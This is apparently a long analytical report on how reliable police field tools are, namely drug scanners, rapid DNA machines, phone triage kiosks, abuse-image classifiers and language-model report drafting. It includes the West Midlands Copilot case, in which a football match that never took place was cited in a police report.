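Makers of handheld scanners say their devices avoid both of the colour test's errors. A near-infrared scanner shines light on the sample and measures how much comes back at each wavelength. The resulting curve, or spectrum, depends on the chemical bonds in the substance. These curves are broad and look alike, so software trained on thousands of scans of known drugs and cutting agents has to tell them apart. The operator sees a name, and sometimes a purity, within seconds. The scanner can read through plastic or glass and leaves the sample intact.

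Raman spectrometers also compare a spectrum with a library, but some cutting agents fluoresce strongly enough to hide the drug's signal. Kranenburg and colleagues add that commercial models can miss small amounts of a drug in a mixture.

The two published tests below compared near-infrared scanners' results with laboratory results. Kranenburg and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Dutch police, used a pocket-sized commercial scanner. *Development and evaluation of portable NIR technology for the identification and quantification* (Fursman, Morelato and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the NIRLab system, which 908 Devices has since bought.

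| | Dutch test | Australian test |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 109 new samples, of which 76 were Amsterdam police seizures | 608 specimens seized by Australian police |
| Who scanned them | Operators in the study, using powder in glass vials | Researchers, in a laboratory |
| Scans that missed the drug | Cocaine 9.4% | Methamphetamine 3.4%, cocaine 6.5%, heroin 8.7% |
| Scans that reported the drug wrongly | 4.4% | None |

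Patrol officers did not use the scanner at the roadside in either test. The Dutch figures are more realistic because those samples were new to the software. On the samples used to build it, the software missed only 2.8% of cocaine scans and wrongly reported cocaine in 1.8% of the other scans.

The Australian finding of no false positives is weaker evidence than it sounds. NIRLab lent the device and developed the models, so the test was not independent. The researchers used two thirds of the specimens to train the software, and the published percentages appear to include those specimens. Only 29 of the 608 specimens were something other than methamphetamine, cocaine or heroin. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged one such substance in ten would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 29 of them. A police force would have to scan many more legal powders to learn how often the device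 mistakes them for illegal drugs.

The Australian test also showed that a library from one country may not work in another. The original models came from Switzerland, where heroin is often brown, while Australian heroin is usually white and in a different chemical form. The models needed further development before the researchers could use them. A police force should therefore test a scanner on local drugs and retest it after each update.

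An untrained operator can still choose the wrong settings. The Australian software used different models for powders and crystals, and for scans through a bag and by direct contact, and it worked best when the operator entered the right combination. Scans by direct contact missed 1.6% of drugs, while scans through a plastic bag missed 7.4%. Most of the additional misses were ground-up samples. Opening the bag would improve the result, but it would remove the protection against dangerous powders that police wanted a scanner for.

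### Substances outside the library

A scanner can identify only the substances it has been trained to recognise, so its response to an unfamiliar one matters. Kranenburg and colleagues tested this by removing every scan of a sample from the library and then using the software to identify that sample. The software first compared each scan with those left in the library and gave no answer if none was similar enough. It gave no answer for 62% of the scans of samples without cocaine.

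That is the right response, but the system then passed those scans to another model, which classified the samples as containing cocaine or not. This model wrongly reported cocaine in 2.5% of the scans of samples without it and missed it in 19% of the scans of samples with it. The system also estimates how much cocaine a sample contains and suggests what the sample is. But its verdict is "positive" or "negative" whichever model produced it, so the operator can't tell from the verdict alone whether the software found anything similar in its library.

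A negative result from this scanner means only that the software did not find at least 20% cocaine, the cut-off the researchers chose. The powder may still be illegal or unsafe. When the Australian scanner missed a drug, it reported either "unknown" or the main cutting agent. An officer who reads "lidocaine" might return the powder to its owner, although Fursman and colleagues point out that this result can indicate weak cocaine.

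Police should ask a vendor what the screen shows when nothing in the library matches, and check the answer by scanning substances the vendor has not seen. If the result could lead to a charge, they should send the sample to a laboratory whatever the screen shows. Because the scan leaves the sample intact, the laboratory can test the same powder.

### Rapid DNA machines

Rapid DNA machines give an operator less chance to correct a mistake, because they use up the sample put into them. At certain places in human DNA a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies between people. Everyone inherits one version of each stretch from each parent. The machine extracts the DNA from a swab, copies these stretches, sorts the copies by length and lists the versions it finds as a DNA profile.

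Rapid DNA machines work well with a swab from a suspect's cheek, because the swab holds plenty of DNA from one known person and an officer can take another if the first fails. The FBI's *Guide to All Things Rapid DNA* (2026) says that a machine produces a full profile from a mouth swab about 85 to 90% of the time and that using one takes about as much training as using a fingerprint scanner. Approved police stations can search the profile against DNA from unsolved crimes while the person is still in custody. By 2026 only Louisiana had fully built this into police booking, according to the Niskanen Center, a US think tank.

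Crime-scene samples are harder to analyze. More than half are mixtures of DNA from several people, according to slides published by ISHI News (2023). Two people can leave up to four versions of each stretch of DNA, and someone has to work out which versions came from the same person. Rapid machines are less sensitive than laboratory equipment, so they can miss a version when there is little DNA. A profile with missing versions may look like another person's or fit too many people.

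Louisiana's state police treat DNA mixtures from the RapidHIT machine as uninterpretable by human review, according to Berry, Andrus and colleagues (2026) in *Computer interpretation of RapidHIT mixtures for DNA match information*. The researchers tested TrueAllele software on mixtures of saliva from two known people. The software estimates how many times more probable the data are if a given person contributed than if a stranger did. This ratio was around 10¹⁵ for people who had supplied 10 to 20% of the DNA and around 100,000 for those who had supplied 1 to 5%. These are strong results, but saliva from two volunteers is much easier to work with than DNA from a worn glove or a door handle, and the company that makes the software ran the analysis.

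### When to use up a sample

An officer with only one swab has to choose between a rapid DNA machine, which is faster, and a laboratory, which is more likely to get a profile. Mapes, Stoel and colleagues (2019) give the example of a ski mask in *Decision support for using mobile Rapid DNA analysis at the crime scene*. A laboratory gets a profile from 90% of masks, and they expected a rapid machine to get one from 85%. In about 5% of cases, therefore, the machine would destroy a sample from which a laboratory could have got a profile.

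Their method is to assign a value to each outcome before choosing. Suppose a fast profile is worth 100 points and a slow one 10, while a failed rapid test loses 50 and a failed laboratory test loses 5. Sending the mask to the laboratory is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points on average. If p is the machine's chance of success, using it is worth 100p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 8.5 when p is above 39%, so at 85% the officer should use the machine.

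These values might suit a series of attacks in which each day of delay matters. If a fast profile scores 50 points and losing the sample scores −500, with the laboratory values unchanged, p must be above 92% to justify fast testing, and the mask should go to the laboratory. The numbers are a matter of judgement, but writing them down makes the officer state how bad losing the evidence would be.

Mapes and colleagues tested a version of this on trained scene-of-crime officers, using written cases. Officers working as usual were inconsistent about when they chose the machine. Those given the success rates for each type of trace based their choices on them. Those who also used the decision method considered time pressure too. Their choices were more consistent with the facts of the case, though the experiment couldn't show that they would solve more crimes. In an earlier study, officers who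 had a machine available tested more traces, including ones with little chance of success. Patrol officers without scene training may well do the same.

Taking two swabs avoids much of the problem when there is enough material. The FBI suggests sending one to a laboratory and testing the other in the field for an investigative lead. Only the laboratory's result would go to court or the national database.

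### Conditions in the UK and the US

In England and Wales, a rapid DNA profile used in the criminal justice system should come from a validated method that the organisation's accreditation covers. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Methods employing rapid DNA devices* (2025) sets out what that involves:

- Validation must identify which samples staff should not put through the machine, such as limited or irreplaceable ones. The regulator recommends tests on at least 1,000 different profiles and 200 more difficult ones.
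- The organisation must check the machine where staff will use it, even if the manufacturer has already validated it.
- The machine should warn the operator when poor-quality DNA may have caused a false negative.
- An operator should not search or load a mixture directly from the machine unless it yields one clear profile.
- Each role needs documented training and competency requirements, and the whole process should undergo regular proficiency tests.

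In its guidance, the regulator also warns that bias may lead officers who already have a DNA profile to release a crime scene before anyone has collected the remaining evidence. It asks organisations to guard against this when they report results, for instance by stating the limits of what a profile shows.

In the US, the FBI has allowed searches of rapid crime-scene profiles in CODIS, the national DNA database network, since 1 July 2025, subject to six conditions. An accredited CODIS laboratory must include the machine's location and operation in its accreditation, and the work must follow the FBI's 2025 quality standards. The cartridge must be approved by the FBI for crime-scene samples and validated by the laboratory. The sample must come from a crime scene and appear to belong to the perpetrator. Qualified laboratory staff must interpret the data before any search, so an officer may load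 the swab but can't decide alone what the result means.

The conditions had little practical effect in the first months. On 1 May 2026 the FBI's guide still listed no approved cartridge. The FBI has since approved one, Thermo Fisher's RapidINTEL Plus, according to HSToday's *FBI Approves Thermo Fisher Scientific’s Rapid DNA Crime Scene Profiles*. Louisiana used the same cartridge in its mixture tests, so the approval does not mean that an analyst can separate the contributors to a mixture from its results. The FBI lets each laboratory decide whether to interpret mixtures and, if so, within what limits.

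The performance data behind these rules also come from specialists. Twelve forensic laboratories in the US and Europe tested the improved cartridges on weak and mixed samples, according to the Global Forensic and Justice Center (2025). Their results show how well the machines work when trained staff use them, but not how often a patrol officer would choose the wrong sample or contaminate a swab.

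The FBI's conditions apply only to the national network. By January 2025, at least seven states had set up programmes to search rapid crime-scene profiles against their own databases, according to Forensic Magazine's *Rapid DNA Evidence Coming to CODIS* (2025). *Regulating Rapid DNA*, a review by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, warns that many agencies use the machines outside the federal rules or without any rules, often with no audits that would reveal a mistake.

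## Extracting and sorting the contents of phones and computers

A phone, unlike a swab in a rapid DNA machine, survives its first examination, so a specialist can examine it again for evidence a non-specialist missed. But this happens only if someone doubts the first result. An officer who sees nothing of interest on a phone may return it to its owner, and then nobody learns whether evidence was missed.

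### What a kiosk copies and what it leaves out

The officer connects the phone to the kiosk, unlocks it with the owner's PIN or lets the software try to get past the lock, and chooses what to look for, such as messages from a particular week. The screen then lists messages, calls and pictures. Some kiosks also let the officer save them as a PDF or spreadsheet.

Kiosks usually perform a logical extraction, in which the software requests records from the phone's operating system and receives only what the system makes available. A physical extraction copies the phone's memory directly, including areas that may still hold deleted data. HMICFRS describes three levels of examination in England and Wales.

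| Level | Who does it | Method | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frontline staff at a kiosk or with a mobile kit | Logical extraction of selected data | Triage and early examination |
| 2 | A force's digital forensic unit or an outside laboratory | Logical and physical extraction | Cases that need more complex work |
| 3 | Experts in a central or private laboratory | Specialist techniques | The most serious cases, and broken or encrypted devices |

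A kiosk can miss deleted messages, data from apps its software doesn't support, and anything the owner keeps online. The online data is often the most urgent because a phone may hold tokens, temporary keys that let an app log in to an online account, and these can expire within days or weeks. In *A Ronin Without a Master* (2025), a study based on interviews with 13 officers in England and Wales, one officer put the wait for a phone examination at nine to twelve months in some places. By then the tokens may have expired, and police would have to request the data through slow and expensive legal channels.

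Extraction tools also differ in what they recover. Privacy International's *Push this button for evidence* cites a vendor's summary of NIST tests in which each tool did better than its rivals on some types of data. It also quotes the researchers Marshall and Paige, who warn that a tool can process data wrongly and still produce output that looks normal. Operators can't easily notice such errors because they don't know beforehand what is on a seized phone. A police force can test its kiosk on a phone whose contents it already knows, and repeat the test after every software update.

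### Police Scotland's kiosks

Police Scotland bought 41 kiosks in 2018 and planned to train about 410 officers to use them. According to its *Equality and Human Rights Impact Assessment (EqHRIA)*, those officers may examine only phones, tablets and the cards inside them, and they search for specified material, such as messages between two people over certain dates. The force has disabled the kiosks' copying function, and operators cannot switch it back on.

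If the officer finds possible evidence, the phone goes to a specialist hub for a proper extraction. If not, the owner can have it back. The force expects to return phones sooner, intrude less on private data and let the hubs concentrate on difficult work. Quick return matters most to people who depend on their phones for safety or care, such as victims of domestic abuse and people with disabilities.

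The design protects well against false positives, because a specialist examines the phone again before anyone relies on what the officer saw. It protects much less well against false negatives, because no specialist examines a phone the officer has cleared. An officer can wrongly clear a phone because the date range they chose was too narrow, or because the evidence is online, where the kiosk powers don't apply. Police Scotland also accepts that some messages may be in a language the operator cannot read.

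A Scottish Parliament committee's *Report on Police Scotland's proposal to introduce the use of digital device triage systems* (2019) criticised how the force tested the kiosks. In 2016 officers examined 195 phones and 262 SIM cards in Edinburgh, and 180 devices in Stirling. The force carried out no human rights or data protection assessment beforehand and did not tell the phones' owners about the trial. It recorded how many devices officers examined but not whether the results helped a prosecution. It told prosecutors that the results were "excellent" in Edinburgh and "mixed" in Stirling, then asked for their support based only on the Edinburgh results.

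The contract cost £444,821 including tax, and the training lasted two days. Police Scotland knew of a 2015 review in North Yorkshire, which had found that officers lacked authorisation in half of the sampled phone examinations and that poor training had undermined prosecutions for serious crimes. The Scottish Human Rights Commission questioned whether the trials were lawful. The force replied that its hubs already did the same work. It postponed the launch several times, consulted its critics and obtained a senior lawyer's opinion that the kiosks had a legal basis.

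The most useful question about the kiosks is how often officers using them missed evidence. The 2016 trials could have measured this with little extra work by having specialists examine a random sample of the phones that officers had cleared.

### Digital media investigators

In 2015 the Home Office introduced digital media investigators to give frontline police in England and Wales more expert help. They are usually police officers who take extra training and advise colleagues on which devices to seize and what data to look for. The College of Policing has trained more than 1,500 of them.

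Wilson-Kovacs (2021), in *Digital Media Investigators*, studied the role in four English forces through observation and interviews. Early recruitment was "slapdash", with forces taking whoever volunteered in order to fill the training places. Some officers learned the skills for their own cases and then dropped out. One officer remembered returning from the week-long course to find that nobody had planned how to use him. Each force had about 30 part-time investigators, whose managers tended to put other police work first.

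In *Effective resource management in digital forensics*, a study of four English forces, an examiner said that 40 or 50 officers were listed as trained in triage but only about 20 were active. A team leader said that officers who had not used the software for six months forgot how to use it and had to phone the unit for help.

Digital media investigators wanted to extract phone data themselves. One told Wilson-Kovacs that police sometimes kept phones for two years and then had to pay £300 for a replacement. Forensic units feared that officers with partial knowledge would damage evidence. One force bought phone extraction equipment for its investigators, but they could not use it because the force had no money for training and the work would not have met accreditation rules.

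The role has worked better when investigators advise on what to examine. At Bedfordshire Police, they attended crime scenes, sometimes with a van equipped to check devices on the spot, and agreed with the forensic unit which devices to examine first. HMICFRS reported lower demand, shorter examinations and smaller backlogs there. But it found that most forces had too few of these investigators and used them mainly on serious cases. Officers dealing with everyday crime had no adviser and were more likely to seize too many devices.

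### Misreading what the phone contains

Even a good extraction can mislead an officer who doesn't know how phones store data. Privacy International quotes Jan Collie, a forensic investigator, who told a House of Lords inquiry that ordinary officers were "pushing some buttons" and passing the output to case officers with even less training. In 2025 an officer in *A Ronin Without a Master* still described extractions as a "data dump to people who don't understand what it means".

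One common mistake is to treat a cached file as proof of a deliberate search. Web browsers save copies of a page's pictures, including advertisements and small previews that the user may never have scrolled down to see, so that the page loads faster next time. Some messaging apps automatically save pictures that other people send to a group. An officer who sees such a picture in a list of images may write that the suspect searched for it. The officer should first check which folder it came from, whether the search history contains a matching search, and whether anyone opened, moved or renamed the file. NIST warns that software updates can alter what a digital trace means, so the answer can change when an app is updated.

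Times are easy to misread too. Phones often store them in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is an hour behind British clocks in summer. A message sent at 00:30 on 15 July may appear in the data as 23:30 on 14 July, which could wrongly undermine or support an alibi. Copying a file can also give it a new creation date, so a picture taken years ago may seem to date from last week. An officer should note which time zone the report uses and check one entry against an event whose time is certain, such as a call recorded by the phone company.

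Officers can also leave out data that doesn't support their case. *Ronin* quotes one officer as saying that police sometimes report only the phone mast covering the place of interest, "even if there's fifty that don't".

Mistaking a partial extraction for a complete one is a more basic error. For *Digital Forensics within the Criminal Justice System*, Griffiths, Piasecki and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 police officers, lawyers, forensic practitioners and others. A forensic practitioner told them that people "think they've got a full copy of the phone" when they may not, and so don't understand what is missing. For example, an argument between two people can look like harassment if deleted replies are missing.

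HMICFRS wants police and prosecutors to stop using the phrase "full download". Griffiths and colleagues recommend that forensic units explain the significance and limits of all the data they provide. At present the court may see only a statement by an officer who has read the extraction. The record of a kiosk extraction should therefore list the software version, the types of data and dates covered, and the apps the software could not read.

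### When the search finds nothing

An officer who mistakes an irrelevant file for evidence will probably hear about it from the suspect's lawyer, but nobody tells an officer about a missed file. Most uncorrected triage errors are therefore likely to be false negatives. An examiner quoted in *Effective resource management in digital forensics* said that if a tool finds nothing, "it simply means that the tool found nothing". But officers in the four forces studied used triage to rule devices out altogether, as well as to decide which ones to examine first.

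Those forces accept the risk partly because a suspect's other devices may hold the same evidence. One manager would not rely on triage in a live child abuse case for fear of missing something. But a longer queue for specialists also delays the discovery of evidence. HMICFRS describes a case in which police graded a device as low priority and found evidence of child abuse on it only months later. In another case, a suspect considered high risk lived near several schools, and after five months nobody had yet examined his device.

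Triage is therefore reasonable when the alternative is a long queue, provided that some devices still go to a specialist after a negative result. These should include:

- devices that the kiosk could not unlock, or that use an app it could not read
- cases that depend on deleted data, exact times or who was using the phone
- cases in which other strong evidence suggests that the material exists
- investigations in which a missed file could leave a child or another victim in danger.

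### Sorting suspected child abuse images

Some phones can hold 130,000 pictures, far more than an officer can examine closely. Software can sort the pictures by comparing them with known abuse images or estimating what each one shows.

The first method uses a hash, a string of characters that a formula calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always produce the same hash, so the software can compare the hash of every file on a device with a list of hashes from known abuse images without anyone opening the pictures. Two different files almost never share a hash by accident, so most wrong matches come from errors in the list, such as a legal picture that someone classified as illegal. If someone crops a known abuse image or saves it at a lower quality, its hash changes completely and the software misses it.

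A perceptual hash solves part of that problem. It reduces a picture to a coarse pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gives nearly the same result as the original. The software reports a match when two patterns are close enough, so choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as in face search.

Image classifiers can find new pictures, which neither kind of hash can do. A new picture may be the only sign that someone is abusing a child whom police don't know about. Developers train a neural network on pictures that people have labelled as abusive or not, and the network then scores new pictures by their resemblance to each group. It can wrongly flag a family's beach photographs, a picture of a rash taken for a doctor, or pictures of adults who look young. It can also miss abuse in dark, blurred or unusual pictures.

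As with live face recognition, false alarms can far outnumber correct results. Suppose a phone holds 130,000 pictures, of which 20 show abuse, and a classifier finds 90% of the abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 18 abuse images and about 1,300 others, so only 1.4% of the flagged pictures would be relevant. At three seconds each, checking them would take just over an hour per phone, or about 220 hours for 200 such phones.

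Automated sorting is far quicker than looking at everything. Greater Manchester Police used an automated process to halve the time spent examining devices in child exploitation cases, and staff no longer had to look at some of the abuse images. Inspectors reported the time saved but not how many images the process missed. Another force would need to know that number before adopting the process.

Online companies use the same methods to find suspected abuse on their services, and they report it to police as tips. A hash match in a tip is good evidence that someone uploaded a known image, but it doesn't show who was using the account, or whether they sent the image out of sexual interest or to alert others. A tip from a classifier is weaker evidence because the picture itself may be innocent. If police act on it without looking at the picture, a parent may have their home searched, and their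 devices will add to the backlog. Someone should also check a sample of the lowest-ranked tips, since a wrong score there can leave a child at risk without anyone noticing.

Sorting software can also create legal problems. Magnet Forensics, a vendor, acknowledged that its classifier had run automatically whenever an investigator opened a case. If the classifier revealed material that the warrant did not cover, the prosecution could lose the right to use any evidence from the device.

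### A worked example with 200 devices

Suppose a force runs 200 seized devices through software that finds 95% of relevant files, and an operator opens only the devices it flags. In one force described in *Effective resource management in digital forensics*, about 70% of seized devices held nothing useful. At that rate, about 60 of the 200 would contain evidence.

Suppose 60 of 200 devices each contain one relevant file, and the software flags 57 of them and misses three. Suppose it also wrongly flags 14 of the other 140. The operator then opens 71 devices, finds evidence on 57 of them and closes 129 without looking. The software seems reliable to the operator, who finds evidence on four in five of the flagged devices but never sees the three it missed.

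The number missed depends on where the files are as much as on the 95%.

| What the 60 devices contain | Devices with evidence that nobody opens |
|---|---|
| One relevant file each | 3 |
| Two files each, with each miss independent of the other | 0.15, or about one in every seven batches of 200 |
| Ten files each, but on six devices they are all in an app that the kiosk cannot copy | 6 |
| One file each, but on six devices it is in an app that the kiosk cannot copy | About 9 |

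Having many relevant files on a device makes the software more likely to find at least one only if it misses files for unrelated reasons. If they are all in the same unsupported app, it misses all of them. In the last row, the force would find evidence on only about 85% of the devices that contain it, even though the vendor's figure of 95% is correct for the files the software receives.

In the first case, the software saves the operator 129 reviews but misses three devices. That may be acceptable when investigating a series of minor thefts, but not when data on one of the three could identify a child in danger.

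A supervisor could have a specialist examine a random tenth of the closed devices. With 13 of the 129, the chance of including at least one of the three misses is only 27%, so a single clean sample is weak evidence that nothing was missed. Over ten such batches the chance rises to 96%, so the force should add up the results of these checks over months.

### Whether specialists agree

Such checks rely on the assumption that a specialist would find what the operator missed. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested that assumption with 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. All of them received the same file from a work computer and the same scenario, a leak of confidential information. They had four to five hours to analyse the file and write a report, according to The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic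 evidence relied upon in court is prone to ‘bias and error’*.

The researchers gave some examiners extra information suggesting strong guilt, weak guilt or innocence, and gave a control group only the scenario. They counted how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails and chats, each examiner reported. None of the traces was complex, but nobody found all 11. About two thirds of the examiners found between five and eight, and a quarter found four or fewer.

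Examiners who had read that the suspect was probably innocent found the fewest traces. Those who had read only weak signs of guilt (the suspect had sided with workers in a pay dispute) found significantly more. Those who had read that the suspect had confessed found about as many as the control group. The ambiguous signs of guilt may have encouraged examiners to keep looking, while a confession may have made further searching seem unnecessary, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

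Examiners with identical information also disagreed. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. The group that read about the confession had the highest score, 0.51, for agreement on which traces they found, and the group that read about innocence scored 0.44. The scores are rough because the groups were small and worked on a single file, but all were well below the minimum.

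In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) had practitioners answer 24 questions about a simulated phone or computer. They concluded that examiners could answer difficult questions, but too few people finished to allow meaningful conclusions about individual ability, and the test was not meant to produce an error rate. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* reports that a completed certification was the only attribute associated with higher scores. Given the small sample, this is only weak support for requiring certificates.

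A specialist who re-examines a sample of closed devices and finds nothing may have missed evidence. Having two specialists examine part of the sample separately would show how much one of them misses. Sunde and Dror recommend giving examiners only the case information they need and testing them with fake cases that they cannot tell from real ones. Both measures would also suit kiosk operators, though the first is harder to apply when the operator is the detective on the case. A trained colleague from another team could run the search instead, knowing what to look for but not whether the suspect has confessed.

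## Using language models to search and write up a case

After an officer has copied and sorted a phone's contents, someone still has to read the messages, listen to the interviews and write up the case. Police have begun giving parts of that work to large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and write an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. An operator needs no training to get a readable answer, but has to know the source material to judge whether the answer is right, and may have used the model to avoid reading that material.

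### What police use them for

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models, and forces are already trying out many of them. A model can transcribe a witness interview, translate it, put the account in chronological order as a formal statement, and list any elements of the offence that the witness has not covered. Other tools summarise intelligence reports, search footage for "a person on a bicycle" or draft the case summary that prosecutors read before deciding on a charge.

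Many tools use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about a case file. The software finds passages that resemble the question and passes them to the model, which writes an answer and may cite them. This reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. If the software misses a relevant passage, the model writes its answer without it.

In the US, the best-known tool is Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon announced in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses the transcript to draft a report, which the officer edits and signs.

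Police want these tools because paperwork takes so much time. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) cites an estimate that officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports. In *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*, Bisknell (2026) reports that the English county's policing boss called AI a "global threat" but said the cash-strapped force had no choice but to use it to meet demand. The force had approved Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data.

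It is hard to say how many police forces use language models. Watchdogs are struggling to find out where and how police use AI, according to *California Lawmakers*, a campaign text by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Many forces are also poorly placed to judge the AI tools they buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that about three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and so very few IT staff. In June 2026 the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* called for a national strategy to help them.

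### Invented, omitted and changed content

A language model can add something that is not in the source, leave out something that matters, or change the meaning of what it keeps.

Hertfordshire Constabulary's trial tool, ADA, wrote witness statements from interviews. One statement described somebody as "a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. A detective could have used that sentence to rule out the right person or to support a case against the wrong one. Some errors are less plausible. In Utah, software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). Someone caught that error before the officer submitted the report.

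A model whose safeguards make it avoid offensive language may drop a swear word from a transcript, although whether a threat was a crime can depend on the exact words. A body-camera tool also omits anything the officer saw but did not mention aloud.

Transcription and translation tools often change the meaning when people use slang, dialect or a second language. A translation tool may soften an insult, for example. Some transcription systems use a language model to correct the text and work out who is speaking. Calder and colleagues warn that this can introduce more errors than it removes if nobody has adapted the model to the task. If the system attributes one speaker's words to another, a victim may appear to have made a threat they received.

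These errors can hurt either side. An invented detail may lead prosecutors to charge someone on a weak case. If the defence finds an invented detail in a strong case, it can use the error to discredit an honest witness.

### Why fluent text hides the error

A language model's invented sentences read as smoothly as its accurate ones, so the reader can't see the problem as they could see blur in an image of a face. The invented sentences also tend to be plausible, because the model chooses words that usually occur together. An operator who listened to the interview can notice that nobody described the woman's hair, but one who has read only the statement has no reason to doubt that detail or to suspect that anything was left out.

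In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast on report-writing software, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn says that people check a new tool's output carefully at first and then become complacent. Data scientist Anthony Berghammer adds that officers may be tempted to skim a report that reads better than anything they could write.

### The West Midlands intelligence report

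In the autumn of 2025, West Midlands Police used false information from Copilot in its planning for a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force was advising Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel on event safety. This was public safety work, not a criminal case, but an investigator could make the same mistake with a suspect's history.

The dates below come mainly from the chief inspector of constabulary's letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and the Home Affairs Committee's report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

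| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The force holds a video call with Dutch police about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024. Nobody records the call. |
| 7 October | Officers brief the group orally, and largely accurately. |
| 10 October | The operation's commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, which does not repeat those claims, the group advises that Maccabi fans should get no tickets. |
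| 24 October | The force gives the group a written report, which cites a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. |
| 1 December | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search. |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. |
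| 12 January | He writes to the MPs to say that it came from Copilot. |
| 14 January | Cooke's findings come out, and the Home Secretary says that she has lost confidence in Guildford. |

The invented match did not cause the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later, in the report that the group used to reconsider its advice. AI may still have contributed to the ban, since Cooke writes that the errors in the letter of 10 October would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend. The oral briefings also gave other reasons for the ban, including expected protests, so nobody can say whether the group would have decided differently without the AI search.

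The written report also contained human errors. It said 5,000 police were deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter who was apparently attacked by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

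These claims would have been easy to check. A list of West Ham's past matches would have shown that one match was invented, and the force had already reviewed the official Dutch reports that contradicted the river story. But some of the material never passed through the force's intelligence team, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. Cooke concluded that the force's assessment was influenced by confirmation bias, which leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe and makes them less likely to check it.

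The force also took months to work out where the claim had come from. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell Guildford about it. A saved record of the search would have shown the source before he gave evidence. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

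West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). But the Copilot search was already unauthorised, so a ban may not prevent another such search. The inspectorate's full report recommends that chief constables apply strict quality checks to any intelligence product made with AI.

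Derbyshire police also have rules on AI, but the IOPC is investigating a senior detective there who allegedly used Copilot to assess risk, formulate policy decisions and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive case information into it. *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) reported that the force had taken an officer off frontline duties over alleged AI-generated evidence. Both accusations remain unproven.

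### Do AI drafts save time?

Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that lawyers and judges rely on it when they decide on detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. A drafting tool must therefore be judged on accuracy as well as speed.

Axon advertised its report-writing tool, Draft One, with a claim by police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it had cut report-writing time by 82%. The figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*. *No man’s hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) found no time saving in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers. In a later survey, about half of the officers who had used the tool still believed it had saved them time. A force that judges its pilot by asking officers could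 therefore buy a tool that saves no time.

Other evidence is consistent with the trial. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, saved no real time, partly because officers had to add details missing from the audio. The ACLU cites a study in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. These studies tested early products, and better models may need fewer corrections. However, no model can recover what an officer saw from an audio recording if the audio contains no trace of it.

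### Whether AI drafts are accurate

In Axon's own experiment, 24 outside reviewers judged narratives without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write. Axon (2024) reported significantly better scores for the Draft One narratives on terminology and coherence, but a report can score well on both and still be wrong.

In a 2026 experiment by Adams and others, 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years, rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted by AI. They did not know which were which, and when asked, they guessed no better than chance. They found no overall difference in quality but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile.

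The accuracy result needs some caution. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.038, which means that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two kinds of report were equally accurate. The researchers compared six qualities, so one such result by chance would not be surprising. However, the AI reports scored lower on all six. The ratings are also opinions, and to measure accuracy itself, a reviewer would have to compare each report with the footage.

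The supervisors in the study approved about 22% of reports whether or not AI had drafted them, and they approved AI reports that they had rated as less complete. A supervisor's signature is therefore weak protection against mistakes in an AI draft. The ACLU finds the study reassuring and suggests that experienced managers can recognise the AI reports' lower accuracy, but the supervisors' decisions are evidence against this.

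### Reading a draft can change what the officer remembers

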